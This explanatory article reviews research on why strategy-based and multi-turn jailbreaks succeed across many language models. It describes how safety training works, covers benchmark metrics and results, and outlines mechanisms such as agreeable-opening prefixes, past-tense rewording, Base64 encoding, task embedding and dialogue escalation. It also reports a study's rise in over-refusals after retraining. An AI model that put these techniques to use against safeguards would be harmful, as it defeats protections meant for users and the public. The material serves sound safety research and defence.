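# Why strategy-based and multi-turn jailbreaks work across many language models

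## What are strategy-based and multi-turn jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT was first released, and many work on one model but fail on another. Two kinds seem to work on more models. A strategy-based attack uses a framing, an argument or a task structure that a person designed. A multi-turn attack is spread over several messages, each of which may look harmless. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues, tested thirteen attack methods on ten models and found these two kinds among the strongest and most consistent across models. It proposed a reason for each, both related to how models learn to refuse.

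### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns language, facts and many skills, including some that its developers would rather it did not use on request. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has two or three steps.

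Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many developers finish with a further round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program or another model scores them.

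Post-training is small compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and checkpoints for every stage of an open model family, so the proportions are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same post-training recipe, reports using 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Those have to cover chat, coding, tool use and much else besides safety.

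Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one simple method. The developers save their fine-tuned model's answer to a request it should refuse. They then use the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) to make the same model refuse that request. They label the refusal as the chosen answer and the first answer as the rejected one. After training on enough of these pairs, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones in the data.

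Safety training strengthens a link between certain inputs and refusals rather than writing a rule into the model, and the link can form around the wrong features. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) added harmless short tasks to its data because otherwise the data "pairs short task requests almost only with refusals". A model could learn from such data to refuse anything short and direct. The refusals also follow a pattern. In the safety-tuning set that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines, most open with a stock phrase and then give a reason.

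*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used one model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, then tested them on other models. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when the attacker could try twenty rewordings of each. This suggests that it had not learned a general rule against harmful requests, since such a rule would not depend on verb tense. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with past-tense requests paired with refusals. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate on requests held out of training fell from 74% to zero. However, refusals of borderline but harmless requests, known as over-refusals, rose from 3% to 22%.

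In machine learning, this problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. One common source is a coverage gap, a kind of input that rarely or never appears in the safety training data. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in training unrelated to harm. A model learned to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half of its training prompts explicitly instructed it to do so. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model had tied the cautious answer to the instruction, even though the other half of its training prompts didn't include it.

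### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation. Let P be a harmful request that the safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some procedure T to it and sends the result:

P′ = T(P), and the model replies with R = M(P′).

A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the reply fulfils the original request. The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true. The judge compares the reply with P and not with P′ because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that nobody could read the intent off it. (Their later formula for the success rate puts P′ in that place, which looks like a slip, since it undoes the point.)

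The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge passes. If S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N attempts

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge that scores the responses and on how many attempts are allowed. Xu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o to score harmfulness from 1 to 10, with a second model as a check and computer science undergraduates to settle disagreements. For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a success rate of 88% with GPT-4 as judge, 73% with a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, and 65% with Llama-3 70B. They counted a request as jailbroken if any of twenty attempts worked. With a single attempt, the rate was 57%.

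A dialogue needs a slightly broader definition, because the attacker sends many messages and each reply changes what comes next. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in a second survey titled *SoK*, define the attack turn by turn. At turn t, the attacker sends a message qₜ, and the model answers with rₜ, based on qₜ and the history Hₜ₋₁ of all earlier exchanges. The new exchange is then added to the history. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the judge's score reaches a set threshold, and fails if no score reaches it within a fixed number of turns. In the simplest case the judge scores the latest reply, but in more elaborate attacks it scores material collected from several replies.

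These definitions treat success as a yes or no. In a 2026 draft framework, Anthropic instead grades jailbreaks by severity from 0 to 4, based on how much capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A technique with a high ASR can still score 0 if it gives attackers only what existing tools already provide.

### Seven types of attack

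Xu and colleagues sort the published attacks by their main mechanism:

- Logprob-based attacks use signals such as output probabilities or gradients to search for inputs that make a forbidden answer likelier.
- Shuffle-based attacks make small surface edits, such as reordered or respaced text.
- LLM-based attacks have another language model write and refine the prompts.
- Multi-round attacks (multi-turn, in the terms used here) steer the model over several turns of dialogue.
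- Flaw-based attacks exploit a particular weakness, such as poor safety behaviour in some languages or encodings.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on human-designed persuasion, framing or task structure.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and mutate them in search of variants that work.

These categories overlap. In a multi-turn attack, another language model usually writes the messages, which may also use a persuasive framing. Xu and colleagues classify each method by the mechanism they consider dominant.

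A strategy-based attack surrounds a harmful request with an argument or task that makes answering it seem appropriate. PAP, for example, rewrites the request using persuasion techniques that work on people. ReNeLLM embeds it in a seemingly harmless task, such as completing code, so that doing the task well requires producing the harmful content. People devised both strategies, though a language model may do the rewriting. Most of these attacks fit in one message, and the attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has.

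A multi-turn attack can withhold the harmful request until late in the conversation. The opening messages ask about a related subject that any model would discuss. The model's answers become part of its input, and later messages ask for more detail on what it has already said. Li and colleagues call this dialogue escalation and distinguish it from three other ways to organize an attack over time: keeping the target fixed while revising the approach after each refusal, exploring several conversations at once and sharing what is learned between them, and splitting the goal into parts that are answered in separate sessions, so that no session contains the whole. A method can combine several of these. In every case, the harmful aim lies in how the messages are arranged, so checking one message at a time may reveal nothing wrong.

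### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The idea that jailbreaks result from how developers train models goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Until then, most jailbreaks had been curiosities that users shared online. Wei and colleagues proposed that two failure modes explain jailbreaks, and tested this by using the failure modes to design new attacks.

The first failure mode described in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. One attack in the paper told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Post-training rewards following harmless instructions like this one, and refusals rarely follow such an opening in pretraining text, so the model tended to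 continue instead of refusing. The phrase itself mattered, since the attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful prompts on GPT-4, but on 6% when the opening was a plain greeting.

The second, mismatched generalization, is a coverage gap. Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model has abilities that safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they guard.

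An attacker who could pick the best of 28 methods for each prompt succeeded on all 32 prompts against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Claude had apparently been trained against role-play attacks and refused all of them, but other attacks still worked. The evidence for the two mechanisms was indirect because neither company had published its training data, and Wei and colleagues left attacks over several rounds of dialogue as an open question. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still listed the two mechanisms as the prominent hypothesis and called the specific reasons for the failures insufficiently understood.

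OpenAI later trained o1 and o3 to reason about a written safety policy before answering, which is called deliberative alignment. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the average ASR was 17% for o1-mini and 59% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Refusals still depended on wording, however. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Their remedy, which was used in GPT-5, judges the reply rather than the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a reward of h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1, so a harmful answer with s = 0 receives no reward even if the request looked innocent.

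Developers have also stopped relying on the model alone. Anthropic protects its current models with access controls, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and performed about the same as Mythos 5 over several turns.

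### Two explanations for the attacks that spread

Xu and colleagues write that many strategy-based attacks succeed by "guiding the model to rationalize harmful outputs through carefully constructed reasoning chains". This explanation resembles competing objectives, because the reasoning in the prompt gives a model that tends to be helpful a reason to comply. Oddly, the same passage also describes the attacks as exploiting "model-specific vulnerabilities", but a weakness peculiar to one model would poorly explain why the attacks succeed on ten.

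They attribute the success of multi-turn attacks to the training data. They write that "most alignment datasets primarily contain short, single-turn interactions", so complex dialogue gets little coverage, and a long exchange may drift away from anything in those data. This is another example of mismatched generalization, but the unfamiliar feature is the structure of the conversation rather than Base64 encoding.

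Xu and colleagues offer both explanations as interpretations of their results. Their benchmark measured how often each attack worked. They did not test whether an attack still succeeded without its reasoning, and they did not retrain a model on longer dialogues. If the second explanation is right, adding harmful multi-turn dialogues that end in refusals to a model's safety data should weaken the attacks, as similar training weakened past-tense rewordings against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first explanation is harder to test because a prompt that argues for an answer usually also disguises the request. A model that complies may have followed the argument or may have missed what the request was for.

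## Do these attacks really transfer better than others?

Both explanations assume that strategy-based and multi-turn attacks work on more models than other jailbreaks do. This claim rests on a benchmark by Xu and colleagues. In most of their tests, the attacker ran each method separately on each model and could write new prompts every time. These tests measure a method's breadth, meaning how evenly it succeeds across models. In a smaller test, the attacker sent prompts made for one model unchanged to another, which measures prompt transfer. Some strategy-based and multi-turn attacks have unusual breadth, but there is much less evidence that their prompts transfer unusually well.

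### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attack methods on ten models, using 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a public framework for comparing automated attacks and defences. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B from 2023; Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024; and Qwen2.5-Max, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B from 2025. They ran each method with its published settings and limited multi-turn attacks to 20 turns. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the archived code and benchmark files date from September 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about models released after that.

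The table lists the attacks by average success rate. The concentration index measures breadth, and a lower value means success is spread more evenly. The last two columns come from the separate test of prompt transfer.

| Attack | Type | Average ASR (%) | Concentration index | Prompt transfer (%) | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Strategy | 66.60 | 0.12 | 32.25 | 0.43 |
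| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn | 61.35 | 0.11 | 30.59 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Logprob | 57.65 | 0.16 | 43.42 | 0.46 |
| CodeAttacker | Strategy | 54.57 | 0.11 | 18.04 | 0.42 |
| GPTFuzzer | Template | 52.24 | 0.14 | 7.84 | 0.31 |
| PAIR | LLM | 50.19 | 0.12 | 28.37 | 1.34 |
| PAP | Strategy | 48.58 | 0.12 | 35.83 | 0.90 |
| Flip | Shuffle | 41.52 | 0.13 | 22.92 | 1.32 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | LLM | 40.17 | 0.12 | 30.00 | 0.65 |
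| MultiJail | Flaw | 29.74 | 0.14 | 19.15 | 0.95 |
| CipherChat | Flaw | 27.42 | 0.16 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
| DrAttack | Strategy | 25.63 | 0.15 | 11.42 | 2.62 |
| BON | Shuffle | 18.13 | 0.16 | 4.08 | 0.42 |

A strategy-based attack ranked first in the benchmark and ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, ranked second, but the benchmark included few attacks of either type. ActorBreaker was the only multi-turn attack, so the evidence on that type comes from one method. The four strategy-based attacks ranged from first place to second from last. They averaged 49%, against 40% for the eight attacks of other types. DrAttack, a strategy-based attack that splits a request into parts and has the model put them back together, did worse than most of those eight.

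The evidence that strategy-based and multi-turn attacks transfer better is stronger on the models that were hardest to jailbreak. The average success rate across all 13 attacks was below 25% on each of o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On these three models, ReNeLLM averaged 58%, ActorBreaker 38% and CodeAttacker, which presents the request as a programming task, 34%. The best attack of any other type was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, at 28%. LLM-Adaptive, third in the overall table, averaged less than 2%. The gap was especially wide on o1-mini, where ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.5% of requests and ActorBreaker on 53%, while no attack outside the two types reached 20%. Gemini was an exception, since GPTFuzzer (64%) and PAIR (54.5%) did far better on it than ReNeLLM (27%) or ActorBreaker (25%).

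### How the concentration index works

To measure breadth, Xu and colleagues adapted the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They replace each firm's market share with each model's share of an attack's total success. If α₁ to α_N are the attack's success rates on N models and A is their sum, the index, which they call CIPA, is

CIPA = (α₁/A)² + (α₂/A)² + … + (α_N/A)².

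ActorBreaker's success rates on the ten models were 70, 79.5, 68, 76, 73, 69.5, 53, 35.5, 25 and 64.5%. They add up to 614, and their squares add up to 40,634. Dividing the second figure by the square of the first gives

40,634 / 614² ≈ 0.108.

The success rate of CipherChat, which writes requests in a cipher, ranged from 0.5% on o1-mini to 68% on Mistral. The rates across all models sum to 273.5 and their squares to about 11,646, so its index is 11,646 / 273.5² ≈ 0.156.

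The gap between the two numbers is larger than it looks, because small differences matter at the low end of the index. If an attack succeeds equally often on all ten models, each has a share of 0.1 and the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, the lowest possible value. If it succeeds on only one model, the index is 1. The inverse is easier to read, because it gives the "effective" number of models, which is how many equally vulnerable models would produce the same index. This number is about 9.3 out of ten for ActorBreaker and about 6.4 for CipherChat.

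LLM-Adaptive is a good test of this reading. It uses a model's output probabilities to search for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It succeeded on at least 91% of requests on six of the models and on at most 5% on the other four. Its index of 0.164, or 6.1 effective models, is among the three highest in the benchmark. Even so, Xu and colleagues name it in their summary, beside ReNeLLM and ActorBreaker, as an example of how "strategy-based and multi-round approaches" combine high success with a low index. They also class it as a logprob-based attack in their own taxonomy.

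The index measures how evenly an attack's success is spread across models, not how often the attack succeeds. An attack that succeeded on 1% of requests on every model would get the best possible score, 0.10, despite being nearly useless. A low index also doesn't mean that an attack works on every model. ReNeLLM scored 0.12, or about 8.5 effective models, but had a 0% success rate on Qwen2.5-Max.

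A less obvious problem appears when the formula is rewritten in terms of the average success rate μ and the standard deviation σ of the rates across models:

CIPA = (1/N) × (1 + (σ/μ)²).

The index measures spread relative to the average, so a high average lowers it. ActorBreaker's rates have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points and CipherChat's about 20, so most of the gap between their indices comes from their averages, 61% and 27%. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the index also can't exceed 1/(Nμ), with μ written as a fraction. At ReNeLLM's average success rate, its index could have been at most about 0.15, even if it had failed completely on several models.

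Xu and colleagues treat a high average and a low index as separate tests when they pick out the most effective jailbreaks, but the two tests partly overlap. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use another language model to write the prompts, have an index of 0.12, the same as ReNeLLM and PAP. ReNeLLM differs from PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo more in how often it works, especially on the hardest models, than in how evenly it works.

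### Does the ranking hold up?

Xu and colleagues wrote a second set of harmful requests, with little overlap with HarmBench, to test whether newer models resisted HarmBench only because it was in their training data. They tried these requests on nine of the ten models, leaving out Gemini, and the results also provide a second ranking of the attacks. ActorBreaker came first, averaging 76%, and worked almost equally well on all nine models (8.8 effective models out of nine). The strategy-based attacks did less well. ReNeLLM averaged 63%, behind LLM-Adaptive (70%) and AutoDAN-Turbo (69%), and CodeAttacker fell to 31%, from 57% on the same nine models with HarmBench requests.

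Against Qwen2.5-Max, ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 0% in the first run to 66% on the new requests, and LLM-Adaptive's rose from 0% to 74%. The zeros may therefore reflect something about the first run, such as a filter or a technical fault, rather than lasting immunity to either attack. The paper's tables also disagree about BON, which tries many random variations of a prompt's spelling and layout. One table reports that it succeeded on 6% of the new requests against Qwen2.5-7B, and another reports 52%. Given this instability, differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one attack works better than another.

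A separate comparison gives less support to strategy-based attacks. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) tested 20 attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, using the same 100 requests. ReNeLLM's success rate averaged 32% on the six models they reached through an API and 28% on the five they ran themselves. A persuasion attack of the same kind as PAP had rates of 6% and 14%. CodeChameleon, which encodes the request and supplies code for decoding it, did best on the API models, at 56%. GPTFuzzer, the template-based attack, did best on the other five, at 85%.

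Hong and colleagues concluded that there was no stable ranking of attack types. On the API models, attacks that disguise or encode the text seemed to lead by 2.3 percentage points, but without CodeChameleon they trailed by 1.7 points. Using a different language model to write one attack's prompts also raised its success rate against the same target from 27% to 61%. All 20 attacks sent the target a single message, so this comparison neither supports nor weakens the result for ActorBreaker. The two benchmarks also used different requests and judges, which can change success rates a great deal.

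Hong and colleagues also sent the harmful requests unaltered, a control that Xu and colleagues' main results lack. On the five models they ran themselves, the plain requests succeeded 36% of the time, more often than ReNeLLM or the persuasion attack. In a fifth of cases on these models, an attack got no harmful answer to a request that the model would have answered in its plain form, often because the model couldn't follow the disguised task. On the API models this happened about 4% of the time.

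A low success rate can therefore mean that a model recognized the harm or that it didn't understand the prompt, and the concentration index doesn't distinguish between the two. CipherChat succeeded on only 9.5% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.5% on o1-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have failed to read the cipher, much as it struggled with Base64 in the tests by Wei and colleagues, while o1-mini's result looks more like refusal. If so, the attack's high index reflects the models' abilities as much as their safety training.

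### What happens when the prompts are reused

All of the results so far concern breadth. To measure prompt transfer, Xu and colleagues generated prompts against one model, the source, and sent them to another, the target. The cross-model transferability, η, is the ASR of these reused prompts on the target. Dividing it by α, the attack's success rate on the source, gives the transfer ratio:

γ = η / α.

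A ratio of 1 means the prompts work as well on the target as on the source. If 60 of 100 prompts succeed on the source and 30 of the 100 succeed on the target, η is 30% and γ is 0.5.

The source models were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The target models, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, were not among the ten models in the main benchmark. LLM-Adaptive had the highest average, at 43%. ActorBreaker, the multi-turn attack, averaged 31%, only slightly more than AutoDAN-Turbo (30%) and PAIR (28%), which use a language model to write single prompts. The four strategy-based attacks ranged from 36% for PAP and 32% for ReNeLLM to 18% for CodeAttacker and 11% for DrAttack. Their average was 24%, lower than either PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo.

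LLM-Adaptive had one of the least even records across models in the main benchmark, but its prompts transferred best, so breadth and prompt transfer can differ widely. Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to language models' tendency to continue an agreeable opening once they have begun it. Wei and colleagues used the same tendency to illustrate competing objectives, and it needs neither a chain of reasoning nor a long dialogue.

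ReNeLLM, by contrast, had twice the average success when it could write prompts for each model as when its prompts were reused. One reason may be that its prompts for the same question vary widely in whether they work. Xu and colleagues had each attack write ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, then measured the standard deviation of success among the ten. The maximum is 0.5, when half the prompts work and half fail. ReNeLLM's average was 0.44, the highest of all the attacks, while CodeAttacker's was 0.06. An attacker who reuses an old ReNeLLM prompt loses the method's ability to rewrite a failed prompt and try again.

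Multi-turn attacks are also harder to transfer because the attacker writes each message in response to the model's last reply, so a dialogue made for one model may not suit another. *SEMA* (2026), a study of how to train multi-turn attackers, handles this by sending the target model the same attacker messages in the same order and letting it write its own replies. A later message may then refer to something the target never said. ActorBreaker could therefore succeed less often on the target model even if that model had the same underlying weakness as the source model.

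Reuse doesn't explain all of the drop between the two tests, however. CodeAttacker is close to a natural control, because it puts each request into a fixed template and doesn't adapt to the model's answers. Its prompts should be nearly the same whichever source it started from, so moving them to another model should have little effect. Yet its success rate was only 18% on the three targets, compared with 55% in the main benchmark. Most likely, these targets refused more of its prompts or were worse at the programming task. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the attacks did when newly written for the three targets, so we can't tell how much of ActorBreaker's fall from 61% to 31% came from reusing the dialogues.

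The choice of source and target models may also affect how well attacks appear to transfer. Two of the targets, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, belong to the same families as two of the sources, and Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. Averages over a handful of pairs could change considerably with different models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, instead reports a separate figure for each source-target pair among five models.

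### Why a prompt can work better on the target

PAIR, Flip and DrAttack have average transfer ratios above 1, which seems to mean that their prompts worked better on models they weren't made for. Xu and colleagues suggest this happens when the source model is stricter than the target, because a prompt can fail on the source and still get past a target with weaker safety training. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts succeed on a strict source and 30 of the same 100 succeed on a lax target. The ratio is 3, although most of the prompts failed on both models.

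The formula allows this because it counts every prompt, including those that failed on the source. *SEMA* counts only the prompts that succeeded on the source and measures the share of them that also succeed on the target. If 8 of the 10 successful prompts in the example also succeeded on the target, *SEMA*'s figure would be 80%, while Xu and colleagues' transfer rate would be 30%. *SEMA*'s figure suits an attacker who tests prompts on a cheap model and sends only the ones that worked to an expensive model, while the transfer rate suits one who sends every prompt to the target.

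The average ratios also exaggerate the effect. In the main benchmark, DrAttack succeeded on 49.5% of requests on DeepSeek-V3, 37% on Qwen2.5-7B, 15.5% on Llama-3-8B and 2.5% on Claude, the four models that served as sources. Its success rate averaged 26% on these sources and 11% when its prompts were sent to the targets. Dividing the second average by the first gives a ratio of 0.44, far below the reported 2.62. The same calculation gives about 0.73 for PAIR and 0.52 for Flip. The reported ratios are probably higher because Xu and colleagues calculated a ratio for each pair of models and then averaged the ratios. With Claude as the source, a 10% success rate on a target gives DrAttack a ratio of 4, and a few such pairs can outweigh all the others. The high ratios are evidence that prompts which rarely beat a strict model can beat a laxer one, but not that these three attacks generally transfer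 well.

*PsychJail* (2026) provides better evidence that a strict source model helps. It trained language models to carry out persuasive multi-turn attacks, with each attacker practising on one model before attacking others. The attacker trained on Mistral-7B, which was easy to jailbreak, succeeded 95% of the time on that model but only 57% of the time on others. Attackers trained on the more robust Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B reached about 84% on models they hadn't practised on. The attackers wrote new messages for each target, so they carried over a skill at persuasion rather than a fixed dialogue. This result is closer to breadth than to prompt transfer, and it suggests that breadth can depend on which model an attacker practised on as well as on the type of attack.

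### What the benchmark shows about the causes

Xu and colleagues give two different explanations for the success of strategy-based attacks and test neither. They attribute the attacks' breadth to reasoning that leads a model to justify a harmful answer. They attribute prompt transfer to PAP and ReNeLLM diverting the model to a task that looks harmless, such as writing code. This fits ReNeLLM, but PAP mainly works by persuasion, so the two may succeed for different reasons.

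Xu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test, though for another purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench to see how exposure to it affects a model, then repeated the attacks. GPTFuzzer's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 87.5% to 6% on Qwen and from 74.5% to 0% on Mistral. The drops were much smaller for ActorBreaker (from 78.5% to 60% on Qwen and from 76% to 58% on Mistral) and ReNeLLM (from 82% to 62% on Qwen and from 85% to 70% on Mistral).

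Training on a set of standalone requests did little against an attack spread over a conversation, which fits the idea of a coverage gap, but attacks of other types held up as well. PAIR barely changed on Qwen, from 51% to 50%, and AutoDAN-Turbo rose from 52% to 64%. Strategy-based attacks did not all hold up, since PAP dropped from 80% to 20% on Mistral and CodeAttacker from 56% to 18% on Qwen. ActorBreaker, ReNeLLM, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo all adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking, which could explain their resilience without reference to dialogue or reasoning. The ActorBreaker paper tested the coverage gap more directly by adding multi-turn dialogues to the training data.

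## Why would an attack made for one model work on another?

A prompt that works on two models must exploit a weakness they share, because only its text carries over from one to the other. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) traces this weakness to how models represent text, that is, to the vectors of internal activations that encode it. If two models encode a disguised request similarly, a disguise that gets past one should also get past the other.

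### Two million answers from 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models had from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined each of 313 harmful requests with each of 33 jailbreak strategies, all from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, to make 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini compared every answer with the original request and scored it from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

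They reduced the ten scores for each input, J₁ to J₁₀, to two numbers. Jailbreak strength is the average and jailbreak success is the maximum:

μ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J₁₀) / 10

δ = max(J₁, J₂, …, J₁₀)

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one answer scored 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The distinction matters because a model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so the result of a test with one answer per prompt would often depend on luck. However, the maximum is a generous standard. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries about 65% of the time.

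Each of the 20 models can be the source for the other 19, which makes 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a score of at least 0.5 as success. The AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed there. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

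AUROC measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, so a high value doesn't mean that many prompts transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, the AUROC would still be 1 as long as those 50 were the strongest on the source.

### How to compare two models' representations

Angell and colleagues compared models by which prompts have similar vectors in each, because the vectors of two models can't be compared number by number. Llama-3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and Llama-3 70B uses 8,192, and even vectors of equal length may arrange the same information differently. The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the vector at the end of each one, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest vectors, its nearest neighbours.

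A toy version with five prompts and one neighbour each shows how the measure works:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Song about rain | Song about rain |
| Song about rain | Poem about rain | Letter to a landlord |
| Letter to a landlord | Poem about rain | Song about rain |

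Each model has five links from a prompt to its neighbour, and the models agree on three. Similarity is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in either:

3 / (5 + 5 − 3) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

In the real experiment, similarity rarely exceeded 0.5, which is higher than it sounds. With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of them. Two random sets of neighbours would share about one, giving a similarity of roughly 0.005.

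The measure comes from research on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations of the world. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the measurement.

### Similar models tend to fail on the same prompts

Prompts that were stronger on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength predicted success better when the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity can't be the only cause.

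The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues took as a sign that it strengthens as models get larger. But only six of the models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

In a talk about the paper, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, and they may have learned from the same data or from each other's outputs. They may also have had similar safety training, which could make them fail on the same prompts regardless of how similar their representations were.

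A listener offered the counterexample of a model before and after it learns to refuse. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but replied that harmless prompts were a harder test of the hypothesis, so a correlation found with them was more convincing.

### Making one model resemble another

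To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They trained Qwen-2.5 7B on answers from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B on answers from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B.

The researchers trained the student models on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions but on none of its answers to harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they added 5,120 refusals that the student itself had generated.

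Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. In the pair with the biggest change, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already very similar.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues measured it by selecting the prompts that were strong on the student and averaging their success on the teacher. The rise may be less worrying than it seems, because distillation doesn't change the teacher. Each prompt works exactly as well on the teacher as before, so the average changes only because distillation changes which prompts are strong on the student.

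Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher. If the student learns to refuse 20 that never worked on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 40% (40 of 100) to 50% (40 of 80), even though no prompt has become more effective.

Something like this happened with one well-known role-play prompt, which had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but did poorly on Llama-3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse the prompt too. But the training mix also contained thousands of refusals, so the change may not have come entirely from Llama. When a listener asked whether the choice of Llama mattered or any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Angell said he didn't have enough evidence to tell.

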